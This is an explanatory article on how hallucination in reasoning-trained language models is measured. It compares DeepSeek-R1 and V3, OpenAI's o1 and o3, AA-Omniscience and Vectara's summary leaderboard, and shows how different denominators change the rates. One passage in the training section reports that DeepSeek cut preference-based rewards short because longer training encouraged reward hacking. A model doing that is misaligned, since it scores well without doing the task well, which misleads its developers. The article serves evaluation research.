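# Evaluating hallucination in reasoning-trained language models

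## What reasoning training is, and what counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact although neither the source it was given nor real-world facts support it. A reasoning-trained model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of reasoning, called the reasoning trace, before its answer. Researchers disagree about whether such training makes hallucination more or less common, and results for one early model show how the disagreement arises. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning-trained model that shares its pretrained network with the company's ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1 got 30.1% right and V3 24.9% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that a model answers from memory. Vectara,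 a company that sells hallucination detection, had both models summarise a set of articles. *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reports that Vectara's classifier flagged 14.3% of R1's summaries as unsupported by the article, against 3.9% of V3's.

These two findings are compatible because SimpleQA gives credit for facts recalled without a document, while the summarisation test penalises any fact that isn't in the document. A model that brings more outside knowledge into its answers could score better on SimpleQA but worse on summaries. Whether this explains R1's results depends on what its training changed and what each test counts as an error.

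### From pretraining to reasoning

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. For DeepSeek-V3, this text contained 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and e-books. Most of what a model can later recall without consulting documents comes from this stage. The resulting network continues whatever text it receives, but it has not yet been trained to hold a conversation.

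In instruction tuning, developers use supervised fine-tuning, which means they collect prompts with good responses and train the network to reproduce the responses token by token. Many then add preference tuning, in which people or other models rank alternative responses. Developers train a separate reward model to predict the rankings, then train the language model further to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, describes supervised fine-tuning as teaching form and preference tuning as teaching taste. DeepSeek-V3 is an instruction-tuned model.

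Developers can train a reasoning model by applying the same supervised method to examples in which a worked trace comes before the answer. DeepSeek gathered a few thousand of these for R1, a step it calls a cold start. R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor, produced several traces for each problem, and the team kept only the readable ones that ended in the right answer. DeepSeek-V3 tidied the language, and human annotators checked the rewritten examples.

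Then comes reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), sampled 16 attempts per question. Leaving aside a separate reward for correct formatting, an attempt at a mathematics problem earned 1 if its final answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not. The algorithm converts each reward r into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of the group:

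advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones, with limits on how much one step can change the model. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. Under this rule, an attempt that ends in "I don't know" doesn't match the reference answer, so it gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer.

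The company applied this stage directly to the pretrained network to make R1-Zero. R1's training had more steps: the cold start, a round of reinforcement learning, a second and much larger supervised round of about 800,000 examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning that combined checked answers with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the reasoning portion of the 800,000 examples, the team sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the correct ones.

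Distillation is a cheaper method, in which developers fine-tune a weaker model to imitate the traces and answers of a strong reasoning model. DeepSeek did this with the same 800,000 examples and six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. The weaker model learns to write text like the stronger model's, and no checker scores the weaker model's own attempts. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) groups reasoning models by training method: supervised examples followed by reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning alone, and supervised examples alone, which usually means distillation.

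### Why mathematics and code supply most of the signal

Reinforcement learning of this kind needs a grader that is fast and hard to fool. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifiable reward as one that comes from a simple deterministic function, without a large model, and usually gives a yes-or-no verdict on the outcome. Mathematics problems with numerical answers qualify because a program can compare two expressions, and code qualifies because a computer can run it against test cases. The method is hard to apply to other tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, restricts it to outputs that something outside the model can verify objectively, and adds that even there the reward tends to capture a narrow notion of quality. Open-ended tasks have many acceptable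 outputs and no unambiguous criterion for choosing among them. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) tries to get around this by recasting such tasks as multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek excluded even mathematical proofs, because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct.

Guo and colleagues list roughly 80,000 reinforcement-learning prompts with checkable answers for R1, of which 26,000 were mathematics, 17,000 were code, and the rest were multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles. Mathematics and code also made up about 75% of the 800,000 supervised examples. Factual question answering was part of a general pool of 66,000 prompts that also included creative writing and role-play. Reward models trained on ranked responses scored the answers to these general prompts. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only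 in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training with them encouraged reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well without being good.

Later developers have widened the range of tasks. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open family of models whose reinforcement learning also covers instruction following and general chat. But a wider range does not close a second gap in R1's training. The checker looked only at the final answer, so a trace with an invented step in the middle and the right answer at the end received full reward. Checking the reasoning as well is harder because free-form text is difficult to parse automatically and, as *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) points out, often needs a language model as judge, which is expensive and noisy.

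### What tests count as a hallucination

Wang and colleagues define hallucination broadly, as a plausible and coherent response that is inconsistent with the input, the context or factual information. Each test covers only part of this definition. To keep the parts separate, imagine a lighthouse at Carrow Point, in Scotland, that opened in 1884, was designed by Ada Finch and has only ever had one tower. A short article about it reads: "The lighthouse at Carrow Point opened in 1884. Ada Finch designed it."

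A user gives a model the article and asks for a summary. If the summary puts the opening in 1894, it contradicts the source. If it calls Finch a former naval officer, it adds a claim that isn't in the source. Either way, the summary fails a test of source faithfulness, which checks whether the source supports everything in the output.

Now suppose the summary begins "The Scottish lighthouse at Carrow Point". The lighthouse is in Scotland, but that fact is not in the article. This is a benign addition, a detail that is missing from the source but true or reasonable to infer, and it is the hard case for any test of this type. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* gives a real example, in which R1 summarises a passage about the television show *Weekly Idol* and correctly calls the show South Korean, a detail that is not in the passage. Vectara takes the label "benign" from FaithBench,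 a set of human-annotated summaries, where it means additions that are supported by world knowledge, common sense or logic and that a reader would accept or even welcome. They are still hallucinations under FaithBench's definition.

There are reasonable arguments for either choice. Someone reading a news digest loses nothing by learning where the lighthouse is. But someone who needs a summary of a witness statement or a contract has to know that each detail came from the document, and a model that freely adds true details will eventually add a false one in the same confident tone. If the prompt told the model to use only the article, adding "Scottish" breaks that instruction even if it is true. The two standards can also conflict. If the article had misprinted the date as 1894, a summary that repeated the error would be faithful to its source but false, and silently correcting the date would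 reverse both results.

Without the article, "When did the Carrow Point lighthouse open?" is a closed-book question, which the model must answer from memory. The reply "1879" is false. The grader (a person, a trained classifier or another language model) compares the reply with a reference answer. A reply of "1884, on the Scottish coast" would count as correct, even though "on the Scottish coast" failed the strict summary test.

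Other questions have no answer to recall. "In what year did the second tower at Carrow Point collapse?" rests on a false premise, so any year a model gives is wrong. Others have a sound premise, but the information needed to answer them is missing, such as how many people attended the opening when no record of the crowd survives. Tests with these questions measure whether the model recognises the problem and either points it out or declines to answer. Better memory for dates may not help, since a model with excellent recall could still answer "1911" to the question about the tower.

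The fourth kind occurs in the reasoning trace. Asked for the opening date, the model writes that Finch finished her apprenticeship in 1880 and that the tower took four years to build, and concludes that it opened in 1884. The answer is right, but the model made up the apprenticeship. A grader that checks only answers would count this as a success, so catching the hallucination requires checking each step in the trace. Graders that check traces also have to decide how to treat tentative statements. If the model suggests 1879 as a possibility and then rejects it, the trace contains a false date that the model never presented as fact.

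Trace faithfulness, meaning whether the trace reflects how the model reached its answer, is separate from all of these. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, list hallucination, meaning plausible but incorrect content, separately from unfaithful reasoning, in which the internal computation and the written chain diverge. Suppose the user adds, "My guide thinks it was 1884." The trace states that Finch designed the lighthouse and that it opened in 1884, and the model gives that year as its answer. Without the guide's remark, the same model answers 1879. Every sentence in the trace is true, but the trace omits the remark that decided the answer. A trace can also be faithful but false, as the trace about the apprenticeship would be if the model did reach 1884 by adding four years to an invented 1880. Fact-checking a trace does not show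 whether it is faithful. To test that, an experimenter has to change something, such as the hint or a step of the trace, and see whether the answer changes.

Both literatures shorten their term to "faithfulness", which can cause confusion. Vectara calls the bottom of its summary-scoring scale "fully unfaithful", meaning unfaithful to the article. Wang and colleagues discuss faithfulness and hallucination in separate sections of their survey, and use "faithfulness" to mean the faithfulness of the reasoning.

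### Correct, wrong or abstained

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". Only a wrong answer is a hallucination, so a score that counts only correct answers does not show how often the model hallucinates.

Imagine 100 questions about lighthouses. Model A answers all of them and gets 30 right and 70 wrong. Model B gets 25 right and 25 wrong and abstains on 50. Model A has the higher accuracy and makes almost three times as many false statements. How large the difference looks depends on the denominator of the hallucination rate:

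| Hallucination rate defined as | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 70% | 25% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted | 70% | 50% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 33% |

All three measures are legitimate, but they measure different things. The first is the chance that a user who asks a question receives a false answer. The second is the chance that an answer is false when the model gives one. The third is how often the model guesses when it doesn't give the right answer, and a model that knows a great deal can still do badly on it.

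The SimpleQA figures for R1 and V3 are the percentages of questions answered correctly. The remaining 69.9% and 75.1% combine wrong answers with abstentions, which *DeepSeek-R1* does not report separately. R1 recalled more facts than V3, but it may not have stated fewer falsehoods.

### Three meanings of "base model"

To find out how reasoning training affects hallucination, researchers compare a reasoning-trained model with a non-reasoning counterpart, which they often call its base model. Strictly, a base model is the pretrained network before any instruction tuning. R1's base model is DeepSeek-V3-Base, so the opening comparison with DeepSeek-V3 is between two models trained from the same base. Surveys sometimes blur this distinction. Wang and colleagues, for example, describe current reasoning models as built on chat models such as DeepSeek-V3, but according to DeepSeek, R1 started from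 V3-Base.

"Base model" is also used loosely for an instruction-tuned model. DeepSeek, for example, lists Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a finished chat model, as the "base model" of its largest distilled model. In other papers, it means the same model with its reasoning switched off. Some releases, such as Qwen3, allow this by offering a thinking and a non-thinking mode in one set of weights. Yao and colleagues use all three kinds of comparison model, partly out of necessity. They compare R1 with V3 because V3-Base was too expensive for them to run and no public service offered it.

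Each comparison isolates a different cause. Comparing a reasoning model with its pretrained network captures the effect of all post-training, including ordinary instruction tuning, and researchers usually have to show that network a few worked examples before it answers in a usable format. Comparing the model with an instruction-tuned sibling removes some of that difference but adds any other differences between the two training recipes. Switching reasoning off in one model holds the weights fixed, so it measures the effect of writing a trace but doesn't directly measure how training changed the weights. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that two released models may differ at once in their training signals, reasoning styles and computing budgets, which makes it hard to attribute a gap in scores to any one of them.

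Some reasoning and non-reasoning models are closely matched. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two variants fine-tuned from one checkpoint on one data mix, with the reasoning traces discarded for the instruct version and kept for the thinking version. Even these two differ in their training data, because the thinking version skips conversations that have no trace. A model described as non-reasoning may also have had reasoning training. Ettinger and colleagues put thinking traces into the data for Olmo 3's base model before any instruction tuning began. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a trace, also went through the supervised stage on reasoning examples built for Olmo 3 Think, because that stage improved its mathematics and code. A comparison of Think with Instruct would miss any effect this shared stage had on hallucination.

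## Questions answered from memory: what developers and leaderboards report

OpenAI published a widely quoted set of results on closed-book questions in April 2025, when it released two reasoning-trained models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. In the system card, a document that describes the models' safety tests, OpenAI (2025) compared both with o1, an earlier reasoning-trained model, on SimpleQA and PersonQA. SimpleQA has about four thousand questions on varied subjects, and PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people.

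### OpenAI's results for o1, o3 and o4-mini

On PersonQA, o3 was more accurate than the older o1 (59% against 47%) but hallucinated about twice as often (33% against 16%). The two models were much closer on SimpleQA. Of the three models, o4-mini had the lowest accuracy and the highest hallucination rate on both tests.

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse on PersonQA because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It was more tentative about the gap between o1 and o3. It observed that o3 makes more claims overall, which leads to more accurate and more inaccurate ones, but said more research was needed to understand the cause.

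To check this explanation against the figures, we need to know what they are percentages of, and the card is unclear. It describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. But if accuracy and hallucination rate were both shares of attempted answers, they would add up to 100%, and o1's PersonQA figures add up to 63%. The simplest alternative is that both are shares of all questions and the missing 37% are abstentions. OpenAI does not say so, but the card also defines accuracy as whether the model answered the question correctly, which fits this reading. The first two rows of the table below are OpenAI's figures, and the others are calculated from them on that assumption.

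| | PersonQA: o1 | PersonQA: o3 | PersonQA: o4-mini | SimpleQA: o1 | SimpleQA: o3 | SimpleQA: o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| Wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| Remainder, presumably abstentions | 37% | 8% | 16% | 9% | 0% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 25% | 36% | 57% | 48% | 51% | 80% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 30% | 80% | 75% | 83% | 100% | 99% |
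| Correct minus wrong, in points | 31 | 26 | −12 | 3 | −2 | −59 |

The PersonQA columns support OpenAI's explanation. For every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. If those 29 attempts were in addition to o1's, o3 got 41% of them right, whereas o1 got 75% right on the questions it attempted. A model with roughly o1's knowledge that guessed more often would produce this pattern. The totals don't prove the explanation, however, since o3 may have gained some facts and lost others.

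The second row shows that o3 hallucinates twice as much as o1, but other measures of the same answers give different comparisons. Among attempted questions, o3's error rate was 1.4 times as high (36% against 25%). When the models lacked the right answer, o3 guessed 2.7 times as often (80% against 30%). Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones leaves o3 only five points behind, and on accuracy alone, o3 is the better model.

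Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a false answer does. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs p points. For 100 PersonQA questions, the scores are:

o1 = 47 − 16p

o3 = 59 − 33p

The scores of o1 and o3 are equal when p, the harm of a false answer relative to the benefit of a correct one, is about 0.71. At lower values o3 scores higher, and at higher values o1 does. Someone who will check every answer might set p close to zero, while someone who will act on the answer without checking might set it well above one. At p = 2, o1 scores 15 and o3 scores −7.

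On SimpleQA the break-even point is lower, at about 0.29, because o3 gives only two more right answers than o1 per 100 questions and seven more wrong ones. OpenAI called the effect on this test minor, which is fair for error rates per attempt (48% for o1 and 51% for o3). The change in abstention is clearer, since o1 left about 9% of the questions unanswered, while o3 attempted practically all of them (its correct and wrong answers add up to 100%). o1 also abstained about four times as often on PersonQA as on SimpleQA. The card's section on hallucination does not give the prompts, so the cause could be different instructions, the subject matter or something else.

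A less likely reading of the card would change one of these conclusions. If accuracy is a share of attempts but the hallucination rate is a share of all questions, o1 attempted only about 30% of PersonQA and o3 about 80%. Errors per attempt would then fall from 53% for o1 to 41% for o3, so o3 would be more reliable when it answers. o3 abstains far less than o1 under both readings, so this part of OpenAI's explanation does not depend on the missing definition.

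### AA-Omniscience

Test designers can settle some of these ambiguities in advance by telling models they may abstain and by publishing their formulas. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, did both in November 2025 with its AA-Omniscience test. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. They designed the test partly in response to the argument that scoring answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing.

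An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the unsuitable ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" had several possible answers, so the agent changed it to ask for the Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer depended on one particular source. The team also ran the questions on models from several laboratories to make sure they were hard enough. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-5 could favour models from the same family if the wording suits them.

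The model under test has no documents or tools. It is instructed to give only the answer, and to say so if it doesn't know or needs more context, because that is better than being wrong. A second language model then compares the reply with the reference answer and gives it one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is less precise than required, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the question is graded as not attempted.

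The boundaries between these grades affect which answers count as hallucinations. The grader's instructions include a question about a version of NumPy, a software library, whose reference answer is 1.5.0. The grader is supposed to mark "1.5" as incorrect, so an incomplete answer can count as a hallucination. The instructions are more lenient toward hedged answers. If a model says it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment but names two philosophers who might have, the grader should record no attempt, even though one of the names is right.

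Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy, meaning correct answers as a share of all questions, and two further measures:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0. It is calculated like the "correct minus wrong" row of the OpenAI table, with the penalty p set at 1. The hallucination rate corresponds to the row above that one, which gives wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly. OpenAI's hallucination rate is probably a share of all questions, so the two can differ greatly. On PersonQA, o3's rate is 33% by OpenAI's apparent definition and 80% by this one.

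Because the formulas are public, anyone can calculate the share of all questions that a model gets wrong by multiplying its hallucination rate by the share it didn't get right. The table below gives this share for four of the 36 models in the launch results, using the accuracy and hallucination rates that Artificial Analysis reported. The last two index values are calculated from those rounded rates.

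| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (Anthropic) | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort (OpenAI) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, but GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about ten more questions in every hundred. Only three of the 36 models, Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, scored above zero, which means they gave more right answers than wrong ones. The team chose difficult questions, so these proportions do not carry over to the ordinary questions that people ask a chatbot.

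Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, 26%, but it still gave more wrong answers than right ones, roughly 22 against 16 per hundred questions. Its rate was low because it abstained on most of the questions it couldn't answer, and abstentions count in the denominator. Counting only the answers that were fully right or fully wrong, about 58% were wrong, so someone who reads 26% as the chance that one of Haiku's answers is false will trust it too much.

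The index has a weakness at the other extreme. A model that always abstains gives no right or wrong answers, so it scores 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models. Its hallucination rate would be 0%. Jackson and colleagues point out that no tested model behaved this way, since the lowest attempt rate was 42% and the next lowest was 65%. They also suggest that a future version deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a whole one. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25, above the 0 for a model that answered nothing.

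The penalty for false answers can decide which model leads. On OpenAI's PersonQA results, o1 leads o3 by 31 to 26 if each false answer loses a whole point, but o3 leads by 42.5 to 39 if it loses half a point. Earlier tests, including SimpleQA, used an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted questions. The F-score also puts o3 ahead on PersonQA, by about 61 to 58. None of these formulas is right for every user, because each reflects a different judgement of how bad a false answer is.

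### Later versions and current figures

Artificial Analysis has changed both the grader and the questions since the launch. The original grader was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders better than three other candidates did. A newer Gemini model replaced it during the first half of 2026. On August 6, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which it selected for strong agreement with human judgement. The same update changed the graders of two other tests. Artificial Analysis reported that the update moved most models by less than a point on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of many test scores.

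The effect on hallucination rates may still have been larger. According to Artificial Analysis's version history, the hallucination component made up only 4% of the Intelligence Index at the time, so a 10-point shift in a model's hallucination rate would have moved the index by 0.4 points. Scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 hint at a larger effect on AA-Omniscience itself. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the model an Omniscience Index of 40. Figures published in September, after the change, imply a score of about 43. The grader may explain the difference, but the two scores could also come from different runs or effort settings.

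The September figures come from a comparison with the next model in the series, Claude Fable 5.1, and are detailed enough to calculate a recent model's error rate with each denominator. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1, at its maximum effort setting, attempted 93.4% of the questions and answered 67.2% correctly, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%. It was therefore wrong on about 24% of all questions and about 25% of those it attempted. Fable 5 answered 65.4% correctly, with a hallucination rate of 63.6%, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions. Correct and wrong answers both rose by slightly less than two percentage points, so the index did not change. The hallucination rate rose by nine points, so the newer model looks worse on that measure alone.

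This is partly because the denominator shrinks as a model learns more. A model that gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30 has a hallucination rate of 20/50, or 40%. If its successor answers 10 of those 30 correctly and is otherwise identical, the rate rises to 20/40, or 50%, even though the number of wrong answers is the same. This may explain some of the increases that accompany better accuracy. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that its accuracy was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's and that its hallucination rate had risen by 14 points to 50%. Artificial Analysis attributed the rise to the model answering more often when uncertain, but the higher accuracy would also have raised the rate if the number of wrong answers had stayed the same.

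Higher accuracy does not have to come with a higher hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort, had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for the company's GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The newer model must therefore also have given wrong answers to a much smaller share of all questions. Unlike the change from o1 to o3, this one is an improvement by every measure in the OpenAI table.

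All of these 2026 results come from the original set of questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced it with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, corrected ambiguous or faulty ones, and added new ones. It also renamed the index the "net score" but kept the formula. Most models score lower on the new set, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores across the two versions. It also released a new public sample and found that scores on the public and private questions agreed closely across 86 models (a correlation of 0.991). If developers had already trained on the public sample, models would probably score higher on it, but they scored an average of 0.2 points lower.

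Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current ranking on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79% at maximum effort. The difference between those figures is the share of all questions it answers wrongly, about 12%. It doesn't give a correct answer to 21% of questions, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answers wrongly, is about 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, share the lowest hallucination rate on the board, at 4%.

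When Fable 5.2 doesn't produce the correct answer, it usually gives a wrong one (57% of the time), while the Gemini 4 models nearly always abstain or give a partial answer and are wrong only 4% of the time. But the Gemini 4 models also answer fewer questions correctly. Every model other than Fable 5.2 has a net score of 64 or less, so one with a hallucination rate of 4% can get at most about two thirds of the questions right. For every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gives at least 12 more correct answers than either Gemini 4 model, and roughly 8 to 12 more wrong ones.

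LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the board, 8%. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis listed another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, in first place with 1%. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises with size among open-weight models, so models this small probably know few of the answers. They do well on this measure because they decline nearly everything they don't know. Artificial Analysis offsets this in its Intelligence Index by giving accuracy twice the weight of the hallucination component (10% and 5%). A model that declined every question would still get 5 of the 15 available points, about half of Fable 5.2's score.

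### Why these rankings do not isolate reasoning training

All three models in OpenAI's table are reasoning-trained, so the table can't show whether reasoning training increases hallucination, although it is often cited as evidence that it does. It shows only that one reasoning model answered more readily than its predecessor. That difference could come from more reinforcement learning, a different pretrained network, or a change in how OpenAI trained its models to abstain. OpenAI tested the latest version of o1, so the o1 results may differ slightly from those it published when the model first came out.

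The AA-Omniscience board includes non-reasoning models, and individual comparisons between them and reasoning models can favor either kind. Llama 3.1 405B, a large instruction-tuned model that Meta released in 2024, had a hallucination rate of 51% when the board launched, among the lowest in the field according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). It also scored higher on the index than the reasoning-trained Kimi K2 Thinking. But two of the models that did unusually well for their size, NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 and Llama Nemotron Super 49B, were trained to reason. Neither example compares closely matched models, so both are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning training.

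The test conditions also differ. Artificial Analysis normally runs non-reasoning models at a temperature of 0 and reasoning models at 0.6. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. This setting can change the reply when a model gives similar probabilities to two dates, or to a date and "I don't know". Non-reasoning models are also limited to 16,384 output tokens, while reasoning models may use as many as their developers allow. This difference should matter little for answers of a few words.

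Some products' scores combine responses from more than one model. Anthropic's service can pass questions that its safety filters flag to another model, and Artificial Analysis tested the Fable models with this feature on. For Fable 5, it recorded transfers in about 8% of tasks across the Intelligence Index, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. Fable 5's results therefore include some answers and abstentions from Claude Opus 4.8.

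Abstention poses a more basic problem because developers can train it directly, whether or not the model writes a reasoning trace. During preference tuning, they can reward a model for admitting ignorance or for always attempting an answer. The large drop from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra could come from such training, from better use of reasoning to judge uncertainty, or from both. The board's prompt also tells models that abstaining is better than being wrong, so the board partly measures how closely a model follows that instruction. In ordinary use without that instruction, the same model may guess more.

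The leaderboard's closest thing to a controlled comparison is between effort settings of the same model, Fable 5.2. The model answers 77% of the questions correctly at high effort, 78% at the next setting and 79% at the maximum, and its net score rises from 64 to 65 to 67. The implied hallucination rates are about 57%, 59% and 57%, and these differences are well within the rounding error. More reasoning seems to help this model recall slightly more without making it noticeably more or less likely to guess. But the model had already been trained to reason, and all three settings let it reason at length.

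## Summarisation tests: what the leaderboards and human checks found

Summarisation tests measure how faithful a model's summary is to its source, unlike SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, which test what a model can recall. Much of the evidence that reasoning-trained models are less faithful to the source comes from Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard, which has ranked models on their summaries since 2023.

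### How Vectara scores a summary

Vectara gives every model the same set of articles, with a prompt that asks for a concise summary using only the article. The company's own classifier, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), compares each summary with the article and gives it a score from 0 (fully unfaithful) to 1 (fully consistent). Vectara counts any score below 0.5 as a hallucination and calculates:

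hallucination rate = summaries scoring below 0.5 / articles the model summarised

If a model refuses to summarise an article, Vectara leaves that article out of both numbers. A model could lower its hallucination rate by refusing the hardest articles, so Vectara also publishes an answer rate, the share of articles that each model summarised.

The rate counts summaries rather than claims, so a summary with one unsupported detail can count the same as a summary with ten. Longer summaries are therefore more likely to be counted as hallucinated. If each sentence had a 1% chance of containing an unsupported detail, independently of the others, about 5% of five-sentence summaries and 14% of fifteen-sentence summaries would contain at least one. Vectara reports each model's average summary length but does not adjust the hallucination rate for it.

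The original set had about 1,000 articles from Wikipedia and outlets such as the BBC and CNN. Half had fewer than about 217 words and a quarter had 42 or fewer, according to Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents for a model to use in its answer.) Some passages are meant to trick the model. In one example from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a passage mentions the song "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure and then James Taylor's album *Hourglass*, and GPT-4o's summary put the song on Taylor's album.

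Bao and colleagues found that some models hallucinated more on shorter passages, often by adding information that was not in the source. Very short passages leave little to summarise, so a model may fill out its answer with information from its training. The original leaderboard may therefore have exaggerated how often models add unsupported information when summarising longer documents.

Vectara sells hallucination detection, so it has a commercial interest in showing that hallucination is common and that HHEM detects it. Its articles about the leaderboard recommend HHEM to customers. But its researchers also helped produce some of the clearest evidence of HHEM's weaknesses.

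### Four pairs of models in early 2025

In early 2025, Vectara compared four reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same companies:

| Company | Non-reasoning model | Rate | Reasoning model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 1.5% | o1 | 2.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 1.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (experimental) | 1.8% |
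| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 3.0% | QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.1% |

The reasoning model did worse in every pair, but the gaps vary greatly. With about 1,000 articles, the DeepSeek and Qwen gaps are each more than 100 summaries, while the OpenAI gap is about nine and the Google gap about five. These last two could easily be chance. Later results also broke the pattern. By August 2025, the reasoning-trained o3-mini, at high effort, was near the top of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* with a hallucination rate of 0.8%, lower than any of the eight models in the table.

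The choice of grader matters as well. Vectara had language models grade the DeepSeek and OpenAI summaries too, using the method from Google's FACTS Grounding test, and averaged the verdicts of two graders at a time:

| Grader | R1 | V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
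| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.9% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

R1 hallucinated more often than V3 according to every grader Vectara used. Its rate was 3.7 times V3's according to HHEM, but about 1.5 times according to the language-model graders. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, by contrast, was more faithful than GPT-4o according to every pair of language-model graders. Vectara decided it was too early to conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more.

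Typical summaries from R1 and V3 were about equally faithful, with median HHEM scores of 0.91 and 0.93. R1's mean was much lower (0.82 against 0.92), so the difference comes from a minority of its summaries. Vectara suggested that many of these were borderline cases. If so, the 0.5 threshold would exaggerate the difference, since it counts a summary scoring 0.49 as a hallucination but not one scoring 0.51. The reported standard deviations, 0.23 for R1 and 0.06 for V3, don't show whether Vectara is right, and V3's appears to be wrong, because a mean of 0.92 with 3.9% of scores below 0.5 requires a standard deviation of at least 0.08.

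### Giving R1's reasoning to V3

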